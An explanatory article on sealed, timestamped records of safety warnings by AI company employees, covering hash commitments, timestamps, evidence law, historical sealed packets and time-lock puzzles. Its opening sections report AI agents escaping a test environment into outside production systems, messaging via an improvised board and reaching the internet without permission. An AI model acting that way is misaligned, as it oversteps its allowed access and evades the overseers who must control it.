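# Sealed, time-locked records of safety concerns by AI company employees

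## What a sealed safety record is and what problem it answers

A sealed safety record is a dated text in which an employee of an AI company writes a warning or prediction about risk. The author fixes the wording so that nobody, including the author, can change it later, and keeps the text closed until a chosen date or event. If the warning or prediction comes true, the record can show what the employee had written and by when, even though nobody outside the company had read it at the time.

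Sealed records suit an industry where a few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build systems that outsiders cannot examine before release. The employees who can examine them have usually signed confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to share the employer's non-public information. A worried employee can raise the concern inside the company, go to a regulator, or break the agreement and speak publicly. They can also seal a record of the concern, either before taking any of these steps or alongside them.

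In an invented example, a safety engineer at an AI company writes a short note on 2 March. The note names one test environment, a walled-off set of computers where the company tries out new models, and gives a 30% chance that a model will reach outside systems from it by the end of the year. In September, one does. A similar incident has really happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

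### The four functions

By October, the engineer wants people to believe the note is genuine. For that, someone must have prevented changes to the text, proved its date, kept it sealed, and had it opened.

The easiest part is making any later change to the text detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text, and it changes if any character of the text changes. If the engineer changed the 30% to 80% after September, the note's hash would no longer match the one calculated in March. The published hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, therefore ties the engineer to the exact wording without revealing it. A colleague who suspected what the note said could still hash likely versions until one matched, so the engineer adds a random string, called a nonce, before hashing and keeps it with the note.

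If the hash is only on the engineer's own laptop, other people can't verify its date. A timestamp from an outside party or a public log gives them evidence that the text existed no later than a given moment. It doesn't show exactly when the text was written, so the engineer could have written the note in January and timestamped it in March. That hardly matters, because people in October will suspect that the engineer wrote it in October. Neither the hash nor the timestamp shows who wrote the note or whether 30% was a sensible figure.

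Encrypting the note is a safer way to keep it closed than leaving it in a drawer. Encryption scrambles a text so that only someone with the key can read it, which means the engineer can give copies to other people without revealing what it says. A hash can't be turned back into the original text, so an engineer who kept the hash but lost the note could not recover it. A time lock keeps a text unreadable until a chosen time. Some time locks rely on mathematics, and others rely on a person or institution that promises to withhold the key until then.

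It is easy to forget to plan for opening the record. By September the engineer may have changed jobs, signed a settlement, lost the file or become afraid to open it. So a record needs a trigger, which is the date, event or number of matching reports that opens it. It often also needs a custodian, who holds the record or the keys to it. If the custodian is a third party who may release the record only under agreed conditions, the arrangement is called an escrow. Opening the record means making the text readable and then checking it against its commitment. An engineer who keeps sole control can also decide never to open the note, and will be most tempted to do so if the year ends without incident and the 30% looks like a false alarm.

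### How it differs from its neighbours

Several more familiar kinds of document do some of this work.

| | Who can read it at first | What vouches for text and date | What brings it into the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed record | The author, perhaps a custodian | A commitment and an outside timestamp | A trigger that the author chose in advance |
| Internal report | Managers or a safety team | The company's own systems | The company, a court or a leak |
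| Disclosure to a regulator | The agency | The agency's files | The agency, if it acts |
| Leak | A journalist or the public | Publication | It is open already |
| Private diary | The author | The author's word | The author or a court |
| Message released on the author's death | Whoever holds it, if anyone | Often only the holder's word | The author's death |

The difference from an internal report matters most, because a sealed record warns nobody. If the engineer seals the note and does nothing else, the test environment stays as it was and the September incident still happens. An internal report might prevent the incident. It also gives the company what lawyers call notice, which is information the company received or that the law treats it as having received. A note the company never saw does not obviously give it notice.

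Most people raise concerns internally first. According to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first reported the problem within their own organisation. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes that safety researchers and evaluators raise concerns as part of their routine work. A sensible sealed record would therefore usually accompany an internal report, and might mention it.

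A diary comes closer to a sealed record, and one with a hash and a timestamp has most of the necessary features. Without them, its date rests on the author's word. A diary is also less private than it feels, because each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other during pre-trial discovery, and these can include private notes. A message released on its author's death has the wrong trigger, since the engineer wants the note to open because of what happened to the test environment.

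The word "sealed" can cause confusion because it has another legal use. A court filing is sealed when a judge or statute restricts public access to it, which is unrelated to fixing a text in advance.

### The problem it answers

Often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) bases much of its case for new whistleblower laws on this point, and the Hugging Face incident supports it. About two months before the breach, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) using an improvised message board, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. These details come from OpenAI's technical report, which Sabin summarised in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents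 broke out* (2026).

Two employees had gone further, emailing top executives months before the incident to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no extra security measures followed. The public learned of this on 29 September from a New York Times story, which appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, according to a Chinese summary of the story by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relayed an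 Axios report that staff at both companies fear their newest internal models are becoming too powerful to use safely, which nobody outside the companies can check.

What AI company employees may say in public has been in dispute since at least 2024. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except their employers, who might be the ones failing to address the danger. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed by name, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

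The signers asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no retaliation for such criticism through an employee's vested equity;
- an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- a culture of open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed.

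The letter does not discuss sealing, but Saunders, one of its signers, gives two examples that come near it in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, when explaining how the letter's principles might work. In one, which is close to an escrow, an independent body could announce that it had received a number of confidential concerns about an issue without giving the details. In the other, which has something like a trigger, an employee reports a concern and talks to a reporter only after a 30-day deadline for a reply has passed.

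Saunders also distinguishes trade secrets, which are information about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it, from confidential information, which is anything non-public, including internal discussions. The engineer's note about a weakness in a test environment would hardly help a rival build a better product, but it is still confidential. The US Government Accountability Office found that sweeping agreements deter reports even when no court would uphold them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable, as Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* notes.

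The law protects employees who raise safety concerns less than one might expect, because many of the risks in question don't involve breaking any rule. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define whistleblower protections as safeguards against retaliation for people who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing. A report that the law covers in this way is called a protected disclosure. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests reveal that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the tests. They conclude that it is highly uncertain whether even this company has done anything illegal.

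The gap has narrowed since 2025. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists rules in California and the EU on incident reporting, model evaluation and risk management, along with protections for whistleblowers. So the 2024 complaint that many of the risks are "not yet regulated" is partly out of date. The engineer's note still doesn't fit these rules well, because in March it describes no violation or harm, only a 30% chance of one.

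Attitudes inside the companies have changed too. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It had 1,224 signers a day later, according to the blogger thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and more than 1,300 by 4 August, according to Josh Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it.

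Employees can now voice concerns publicly in a statement their bosses have also signed. Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the first day's list of signers, and 267 of the 1,134, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The list doesn't include their reasons, and some may just dislike publicity. The more important limit is that the statement names no system or test environment. A public letter with a thousand signers has to leave out such details, and the engineer's note consists of them. The signers also did not ask for any new right to disclose them.

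Suppose the engineer waits until October to speak. By then, other colleagues also say they saw the incident coming. Some did, others sincerely misremember, and one or two have a grudge. Outsiders cannot easily tell them apart, and the company can always answer that everything looks obvious afterwards. OpenAI itself wrote "with the benefit of hindsight" when it conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The September incident could not have influenced a 30% estimate timestamped in March.

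Warnings are even easier to dismiss when they come from someone who has fallen out with the company. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They accuse OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety, while OpenAI says that they broke its policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns, as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says the stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in. Sealed notes from before the dispute could show what the three had been worried about and since when, but not why OpenAI fired them.

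Ordinary email can also leave a dated record of a concern. The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives used no cryptography, and their warning came out with its date attached. Investigators can obtain such messages too. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that attorneys general in other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. A sealed copy may therefore add little when the employee has already complained in writing. But the company runs the mail server, employees lose their mailboxes when they leave, and outsiders will read the message only if there is a lawsuit, an investigation or a leak. How much a sealed copy adds depends on how often companies' own files are lost or never disclosed, which is hard to know from outside.

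Two searches found no scheme that does exactly this for AI company employees. The most similar projects are the Psst Safe, a deposit service for whistleblowers, and a web app for sealed predictions built by George, a pseudonymous AI worker. An engineer who wanted to seal a warning today would have to combine general-purpose tools.

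## Proving what was written and when: hash commitments and timestamps

The engineer in the invented example needs the commitment and the timestamp to hold up in October, when the company will look for reasons to doubt the March note. The techniques for both are about 35 years old and cost almost nothing, but an author can make mistakes with them that nobody can fix later.

### Commit and reveal

Cryptographers call the basic procedure commit and reveal. For the engineer's note it goes like this:

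1. The engineer writes the final text and saves it as a file.
2. A computer generates a random string, the nonce.
3. The engineer joins the nonce to the text and computes the hash of the result.
4. The engineer publishes the hash and keeps the text and the nonce private.
5. After the incident, the engineer publishes the text and the nonce.
6. Anyone who doubts the note joins the two, computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

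A commenter in *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, describes nearly the same method, using a nonce of about 100 characters and SHA-512, a hash function that turns any text into a string of 512 bits. George's app for sealed predictions uses a related function, SHA-256, and publishes the nonce with the text on the reveal date so anyone can repeat the check.

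If the engineer retypes the note from a printout and a straight quotation mark becomes a curly one, the hashes won't match, and a stranger can't tell this accident from a forgery. So the engineer has to keep the original file. The engineer also has to fix in advance where the nonce ends and the text begins, or a critic could say that a few characters moved from one to the other. George's app separates them with a colon, and a fixed-length nonce would also work.

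A good commitment is hiding, which means that nobody can learn anything useful about the text from the published value. This protects the engineer, because the company can't use the value to work out what the engineer wrote. A good commitment is also binding, which means that the engineer can't find a different text that fits the same value and later pass it off to others as the original.

Binding depends on the hash function h being what Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, call "collision-free", meaning that no feasible amount of computing will find two different strings x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′). The weaker guarantee that nobody can find a second string with the same hash as a given string isn't enough here, because the engineer chooses both strings. An engineer who could find collisions could write two notes in March, one predicting a breach and one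 predicting none, publish the hash they share, and later reveal whichever turned out right. Finding a SHA-256 collision by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ hash computations, which is far more than anyone can feasibly perform.

Hiding is easier to get wrong. Suppose the engineer hashes a single sentence with no nonce. The company knows its own systems and has probably read much of the engineer's writing, so it could combine 100 systems, 100 possible failures and 100 probabilities into a million plausible sentences. A machine that tries a billion guesses a second could test them all in a millisecond. In a smaller example from the LessWrong discussion, anyone can reverse the hash of the word "cats" by trying every word in the dictionary.

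A nonce of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even if the company has guessed the sentence exactly, the same machine would need around 10²² years to try every nonce with it, so the company can't confirm the guess. The nonce has to come from a computer's random generator, because a phrase the engineer makes up is much easier to guess than it seems. Another commenter on LessWrong prefers HMAC, a standard method of hashing a message together with a secret key. The key serves the same purpose as the nonce, so the author can safely commit to a message as short as the single letter "Y".

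The engineer has to keep the nonce safe. If it is lost, nobody can check the note against its hash. If somebody steals it, guessing the note's text from the hash becomes easy again. The LessWrong commenters suggest keeping the nonce on paper or in a password manager. A work laptop is a bad place for it, because the company may be able to search the laptop and will take it back when the engineer leaves.

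### Opening one paragraph

With a single hash over the whole note, the engineer has to reveal the whole note to prove any part of it. Suppose the note has eight paragraphs, and the third gives the 30% forecast while the fourth describes the weakness in the test environment. In October the engineer may want to prove the forecast without disclosing the weakness, which the company is still repairing.

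A Merkle tree solves this. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, used such trees to combine documents from many people under one published hash, and credit the cryptographer Ralph Merkle with an earlier use in a directory of encryption keys. The same construction works on the paragraphs of one note, where h(x, y) means the hash of x and y joined together:

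- The engineer gives each paragraph its own nonce and hashes the two together, which yields eight values, a₁ to a₈.
- The engineer hashes these in pairs: b₁ = h(a₁, a₂), b₂ = h(a₃, a₄), b₃ = h(a₅, a₆) and b₄ = h(a₇, a₈).
- Then the engineer pairs the results, c₁ = h(b₁, b₂) and c₂ = h(b₃, b₄), and finally computes the root, h(c₁, c₂).

The engineer publishes and timestamps only the root. To open the third paragraph, the engineer shows the paragraph, its nonce, and the values a₄, b₁ and c₂. A reader computes a₃ from the paragraph and nonce, combines a₃ with a₄ to get b₂, combines b₁ with b₂ to get c₁, and combines c₁ with c₂. If the result equals the published root, the paragraph was in the note. Eight paragraphs require three extra values because 2³ = 8, and a thousand would require ten. Bayer and colleagues add that the author must record which side each value goes on, since h(x, y) and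 h(y, x) are different.

Each paragraph needs its own nonce. Opening the third paragraph discloses a₄, a hash of the fourth. If all eight paragraphs shared a nonce, the engineer would have disclosed that nonce too, and the company could check guesses at the fourth paragraph against a₄.

A reader who sees only the third paragraph can't tell whether the writer retracted it in the fourth. But the extra values show that the note has other parts, so a sceptic can at least ask for them. A journalist might accept a single paragraph, but a company defending itself in court would probably demand the rest.

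### Putting a date on the hash

Haber and Stornetta started from a simple scheme they called a digital safety-deposit box. The author sends a document to a service, which records the time and keeps a copy. This would be a poor way to handle a confidential safety note because the service could read the note or lose or damage its copy, and nothing would prevent it from colluding with someone to record a false date.

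Sending the hash instead of the document keeps the contents private, and the timestamping service no longer needs to store anything. The service adds the date to the hash, digitally signs both and returns the result to the author as a certificate. But a dishonest service could still sign a false date.

Their main solution was to link the certificates. Each one contains a sequence number, the time, the client's identity and hash, and data from the previous certificate, including a hash of that certificate's own linking data. Every certificate therefore depends on the whole chain before it. Suppose that in October the service agrees to backdate the engineer's new note to 2 March. The next certificate it issued on 2 March would have to contain the hash of that note, but another client has had that certificate since the spring. To insert the note anyway, the service would need a hash collision.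 The service can't date a document in the future either, because the certificate would need data from requests that nobody has made yet. The only fraud left is to fake an entire chain long enough to exhaust whoever is checking it.

Publishing the chain's latest value periodically makes even that very hard. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows photographs from 2018 of Haber with the current hash circled in the New York Times. Bayer and colleagues point out that many libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, and a forger would have to alter every copy.

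Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. The document's hash goes into a random-number generator, whose output selects a set of other users, and each of them signs and dates the hash. Someone who wanted a false date would need a hash that selected only dishonest users. If one user in ten is dishonest and each hash selects 20 witnesses, finding one takes about 10²⁰ attempts on average, or some 3,000 years at a billion a second. The engineer could get a weaker version by emailing the hash to five friends, but because the engineer chose them, a critic could say they were willing to lie.

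*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, specifies how a time-stamping authority should work, and many services now follow it. The requester sends a hash, and the authority returns a signed token that contains the hash, a serial number and the time. The authority must use a trustworthy clock, stamp only hashes, and leave the requester's identity out of the token. It must not examine a hash beyond its type and length. Omitting the identity suits an employee who wants to stay anonymous, although the authority's computers may still log where the request came from.

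The weak point is the authority's signing key. A thief who copies it can issue tokens with any date, so nobody can trust any token signed with that key, even a genuine one. Adams and colleagues suggest keeping a log of every token issued and getting a second token from a different authority. An engineer should get the second token, which takes a few minutes.

A public blockchain, a chain of linked hashes that thousands of computers copy and extend, removes the need to trust any one authority. The founding paper of Bitcoin, the best-known example, cites both time-stamping papers from the early 1990s. A LessWrong commenter suggests sending a small sum between two of one's own Bitcoin wallets with the hash in the message field. Once others have added later blocks, changing the hash would mean redoing the computation for its block and all those after it. A Bitcoin block's timestamp can be off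 by an hour or two, which hardly matters for showing that a note was written before a given month. However, buying bitcoin can leave records that identify the buyer, and the transaction stays public permanently.

George chose not to use a blockchain, partly because it would be slower and costlier and partly because people might mistake the project for a "crypto app". The dates in the app therefore depend on George's own server, unless a user also gets the hash timestamped elsewhere.

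Paper methods also work. Haber and Stornetta describe laboratory notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages that a notary stamps at intervals. A notary could also stamp a printout of a hash without learning what it covers. Haber and Stornetta also mention mailing a letter to oneself and leaving it unopened. The postmark gives a date, but a LessWrong commenter objects that most people can't tell whether the envelope has been opened since.

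### What a timestamp leaves open

"No later than March" is the main thing the engineer needs to show in October, but people easily read more into a timestamp.

An RFC 3161 token doesn't name the note's author, so a colleague who found the file and the nonce could open the note and claim it. The simplest precaution is for the engineer to include their name in the text before hashing it, because a thief could not remove the name without changing the hash. Anybody can type a name, though, so a digital signature is stronger evidence of authorship. The engineer computes it with a secret key, and others check it with a matching public key they already know is the engineer's. If the engineer signs the note, seals the signature with the text and timestamps the bundle, the engineer's identity stays hidden until the bundle is opened. Bayer and colleagues showed that such a signature can still be trusted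 if somebody steals the key later, because the timestamp places the signature before the theft.

A timestamp doesn't show that the text is true. A note that a model escaped in February gets the same timestamp whether or not it happened. Showing that it happened requires other evidence, such as system logs, test results or witnesses.

Bayer and colleagues explain that to show a text was written no earlier than some date, the author has to include something nobody could have predicted, such as that morning's headlines or the hash of the latest Bitcoin block. A note that contains a block hash from 1 March and has a timestamp from 2 March took its final form between those dates. This could matter if the engineer wants to show that the concern remained in March, after the company said it had fixed the problem. But the engineer could have pasted an old paragraph under a new headline. Haber and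 Stornetta concede that if any time can pass between writing a document and timestamping it, no method can do more than rule out back-dating.

Timestamps also become less secure as researchers find weaknesses in the hash functions they use. George's post opens with a prediction that another LessWrong user sealed in January 2011 with the hash function SHA-1. In 2017 researchers produced the first SHA-1 collision, two different files with the same hash. The old prediction is probably still safe, because a forger would need to find a new text that matches an already published hash, which is much harder than creating two texts that match each other. A SHA-1 commitment made today would prove little, because its author could have prepared two texts with the same hash.

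If a record may stay closed for decades, its timestamp has to be renewed with a newer method before the old one fails. Haber and Stornetta proposed this in 1991 but got a detail wrong, which Bayer and colleagues corrected a year later. The record's author has to stamp the document and the old certificate together. If only the certificate were stamped, someone who can produce collisions for the old hash function could put a different document under a genuine certificate.

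### Standing in court

A journalist can check a hash in a minute, but before a US court admits a document, the party offering it has to authenticate it, which means giving enough evidence that the document is what the party says it is. Authenticating electronic records could be expensive. At Chelsea Manning's court-martial in 2013, the judge ruled that the prosecution could use a saved copy of a WikiLeaks page if it brought the web archive's records custodian from San Francisco to Maryland to testify, according to *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* (2016), an article in the legal journal Judicature.

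Two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1 December 2017, let a written certificate replace such a witness. Rule 902(13) covers a record from "an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result", in the words of US Courts' *Rule 902. Evidence That Is Self-Authenticating*. A timestamp token or a blockchain entry should fit that description. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file and checked by "a process of digital identification", which usually means comparing hashes. In both cases a qualified person signs the certificate, and the other side gets notice and a chance to object.

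The Judicature article illustrates Rule 902(14) with a hypothetical bank robbery. A technician in San Diego copies a suspect's phone, confirms by hash that the copy is exact, and sends it to a colleague in Atlanta, who finds incriminating messages on it. Under the new rule, only the colleague in Atlanta has to testify. In the same way, an expert could certify that the file the engineer produces in October is identical to one whose hash was recorded in a public log in March.

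Older rules let companies authenticate their business records by certificate, but an employee's private warning isn't a business record. Joseph explains in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that a certificate under Rule 902(13) takes the same form but doesn't require the record to come from regular business activity.

Neither rule settles who wrote a document. In *United States v. Browne*, a criminal case about Facebook chats, the defendant argued that nothing tied him to an account in the name of "Billy Button". The court looked at his own statement to the police, the victims' testimony and a phone at his home. An engineer who opens a note in person can testify to having written it. The rules would help most with proving the date, because the company will attack the engineer's own word on that. Even an authentic note can face a hearsay objection.

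Vermont has gone further for blockchains. Under the *Blockchain enabling* section of the Vermont Statutes, courts presume that a record verified through a valid use of blockchain technology is authentic and that its date is the date it entered the chain. They also presume that the person the blockchain identifies as having made the entry did make it. The opposing party then has to produce evidence against these presumptions. The statute expressly excludes any presumption that the contents are true. To have the record admitted without a witness, a party needs a qualified person's sworn declaration, which must state that keeping the record on the blockchain was a regular activity. A prediction service that regularly uses a blockchain could probably make that statement, but an engineer who used Bitcoin once might struggle to. Vermont's Supreme Court has also written blockchain records into the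 state's rules of evidence, according to ABA Journal's *Some states are allowing people and companies to use blockchain to authenticate*.

EU law favours timestamps from licensed providers. Article 41 of the eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identification and trust services, forbids courts to reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic or falls short of the "qualified" grade. For a qualified timestamp, courts must presume that the date is accurate and the data unaltered, and every member state must recognise it. Article 42 requires that the method make undetected changes to the data practically impossible, that the clock follow Coordinated Universal Time, and that a qualified provider sign the timestamp or use an equivalent method. An ordinary Bitcoin entry doesn't meet these conditions, so an engineer in Paris or Dublin would do well to get a qualified timestamp even if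 the hash is already on a blockchain.

China's Hangzhou Internet Court accepted blockchain evidence in a copyright case in June 2018. The plaintiff had used an outside service to capture the infringing web page and record a hash of the capture on public blockchains. Before accepting the evidence, the court examined whether the service was independent of the plaintiff, whether its method of capturing pages was reliable, and whether the hashes matched. A judge dealing with a sealed safety note would probably ask similar questions about how the engineer made it.

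### Anagrams and sealed packets

Scientists had the engineer's problem centuries before computers. They wanted credit for a discovery without revealing it before they were sure. After seeing what were in fact Saturn's rings, Galileo published a string of 37 jumbled letters, which he later rearranged into a Latin sentence meaning that he had observed the most distant planet to have a triple form.

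An anagram hides its text fairly well, but its author can later claim it meant something else. When the astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to solve Galileo's anagram, he rearranged its 37 letters into a greeting to two moons of Mars. The letters fit both this sentence and Galileo's own exactly, so Galileo could have claimed either discovery.

The French Academy of Sciences has a sturdier system, in which it keeps sealed packets, or *plis cachetés*, in its archives to establish the date of a discovery without publishing it. Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, who have both chaired the committee in charge of the packets, recount the history of the system in Pour la Science (2013). The official count starts in 1735 and had passed 18,000 by 2012. Some deposits are older, including one that was to be opened only after a particular event. In 1701 the mathematician Johann Bernoulli sent the Academy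 a packet with his solutions to a problem set by his brother Jakob, and asked that it stay closed until Jakob's own solutions had appeared.

The Academy's current rules, *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), show how an institution can do the work of a hash and a timestamp by hand. The Academy writes the date of acceptance and a serial number on the packet, in a register and on the author's receipt. It refuses packets closed with adhesive tape. An author may deposit no more than two a year, which happens to make it harder to seal many guesses and open only the good ones. The author can ask the Academy to open the packet after two years, or take it back unopened at any time. Heirs may have it opened but may not withdraw it, and after a hundred years the Academy may open it without anyone's consent.

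A packet never gave its author much legal power. An 1844 French law barred authors from using a packet to claim priority over a patent if the packet was opened after the patent application. But packets sometimes counted in disputes over scientific credit. In December 1846 the Academy registered a packet from an American, Charles Jackson, about using ether to dull pain in dental operations, and opened it the following month. William Morton claimed the same discovery. The Academy drew on the packet and awarded prizes to both men.

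Other packets show that a reliable date can be useless. On 20 July 1869 Louis Pasteur read a paper on a silkworm disease that an Austrian team had published five days earlier. He hurriedly wrote a rebuttal and deposited it on 26 July "to avoid any debate about priority", but the date only confirmed that the Austrians had published first. In 1903 and 1904 the physicist René Blondlot published 14 notes in the Academy's journal on N-rays, a supposed new form of radiation. For four of them, he had first sealed a packet with a similar title. N-rays turned out not to exist, and neither Blondlot nor anyone else who had sealed a packet on them ever asked for one to be opened.

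Depositors have asked the Académie des sciences to open or return only a small share of their sealed packets. Carosella and Buser suspect that most packets mattered to their depositors only if somebody else claimed the same discovery. In the Académie's newsletter (2001), Buser called the contents very often disappointing and said that the committee picks out extremely few for a closer look. This was so even though many depositors were eminent scientists, so employees' safety notes will probably vary in quality too. But a safety warning doesn't have to be brilliant to be useful, as long as it is specific and early.

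Packet 11,668 is the great exception. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician whose Jewish family had fled Berlin in 1933, was a telephone operator in the French army in the winter of 1939–40. He wrote up his research in a school notebook, probably during his shifts, and posted it to the Academy, which accepted it on 26 February 1940. In June, with his regiment surrounded, Doeblin destroyed his papers and shot himself to avoid capture by the Germans.

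The notebook described the motion of a particle moved by both chance and a steady drift. Other mathematicians calculated the probabilities by solving an equation, but Doeblin followed the particle's path and showed that its random part behaves like the simplest kind of random motion timed by an irregular clock. Others rediscovered the theorem only about twenty years later. The notebook also contains an early sketch of the calculus that Kiyosi Itô made famous. *Comments on the life and mathematical legacy of Wolfgang Doeblin* (Bru and Yor, 2002) includes an English translation of its main results.

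The Academy's register left no doubt about the date, and the Academy had also kept Doeblin's notebook. Without the notebook, a hash in a newspaper could not have proved the date, because no text would have survived to check against it. Even so, the packet nearly stayed shut until 2040. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Kahane recalls in *L'affaire Doeblin* (2006) that the historian Bernard Bru learned of it only from a letter in another mathematician's papers, while preparing a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Doeblin's death. Opening it early required the consent of Doeblin's brother. A first attempt failed, but the Academy opened the packet on 18 May 2000, after Buser approached the brother.

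## Keeping a record closed until a set date: time locks and how they fail

Doeblin's notebook went unread for sixty years, and the engineer's note might never be read. Publishing a hash of the note doesn't oblige the engineer to reveal the text, and no one can recover the text from the hash if the engineer loses the file.

Boneh and Naor's *Timed Commitments* adds a third phase, forced opening, to the commit and reveal phases. If the author refuses to reveal the text, whoever holds the commitment can recover it by running a long computation. Other time locks also aim to make the text readable without the author's help.

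A time lock works only if someone other than the author has the encrypted note, so the engineer would post the encrypted file publicly or send it to several people who can't read it yet. The engineer can keep a readable copy and reveal the note early, in October, after the September incident. With the lock, the note becomes readable on 31 December even if the engineer no longer wants it to.

### Puzzles that take a fixed amount of work

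Encrypting a record with a key short enough for a computer to guess in about ten months does not reliably keep it closed for that long. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) gives two reasons. A thousand computers can each search a thousandth of the possible keys, and a single computer might find the right key on the first day. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner wanted a task that extra machines can't speed up.

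The time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, then publishes n and t, the number of squarings required. The solver starts with a number such as 2, squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on the remainder, for t squarings in all. Starting from 2, the result is 2^(2^t) mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so splitting the work among many computers doesn't make it faster.

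Anyone who knows p and q, as the maker does, can shorten the calculation by working out φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1) and replacing the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by φ(n). Take p = 23, q = 47 and t = 10, so that n = 1,081 and φ(n) = 1,012. The solver has to do ten squarings in a row, starting from 2, which give 4, 16, 256, 676, 794, 213, 1,048, 8, 64 and 853. The maker calculates 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves 12 after division by 1,012, and then 2¹² = 4,096, which leaves 853 after division by 1,081.

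The shortcut saves little with numbers this small. But when t is 80 trillion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications, while the solver still needs 80 trillion. To take the same shortcut, the solver would have to find φ(n), which is as hard as splitting n into its primes.

To lock the note, the engineer encrypts it with an ordinary random key, adds the puzzle's answer to the key, publishes the sum and erases p and q. Whoever solves the puzzle can subtract the answer to get the key and read the note. The method's main attraction is that the engineer doesn't have to trust any outside party. But if the engineer fails to erase the primes, a thief could steal them and use the shortcut to read the note early.

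The puzzle fixes how much computing is needed to open the note, but the engineer wants it to open on a particular date. Rivest and colleagues point out that a ten-year puzzle needs a computer running for ten years, so if nobody starts it until year five, the answer comes in about year fifteen. They thought the method best for locks of under a month. For the note to open on time, somebody would have to start the engineer's ten-month puzzle on 2 March. If nobody started until the incident in September, the note would open the following July.

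It is also hard to predict how fast computers will be able to square numbers. In 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science closed a time capsule for its 35th anniversary, and Rivest made a puzzle called LCS35 to keep it closed for another 35 years. According to his *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a computer of the time managed about 3,000 squarings a second. He assumed that speeds would grow by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that, so he set the puzzle at about 80 trillion squarings.

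Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished the 80 trillion squarings on 15 April 2019, about 15 years early. They took him 3 years and 3 months on the kind of chip found in home computers, or about 780,000 squarings a second, more than ten times the rate Rivest had forecast for those years. A second team, Cryptophage, finished on 10 May after only two months, using a programmable chip and a new method of squaring. Rivest said in MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* that nobody had found a way around the squarings, but each one had become much faster than predicted. In 2013, Gwern's survey *Time-lock encryption* had suggested that LCS35 would take far more than 35 years, because chip speeds had stopped rising.

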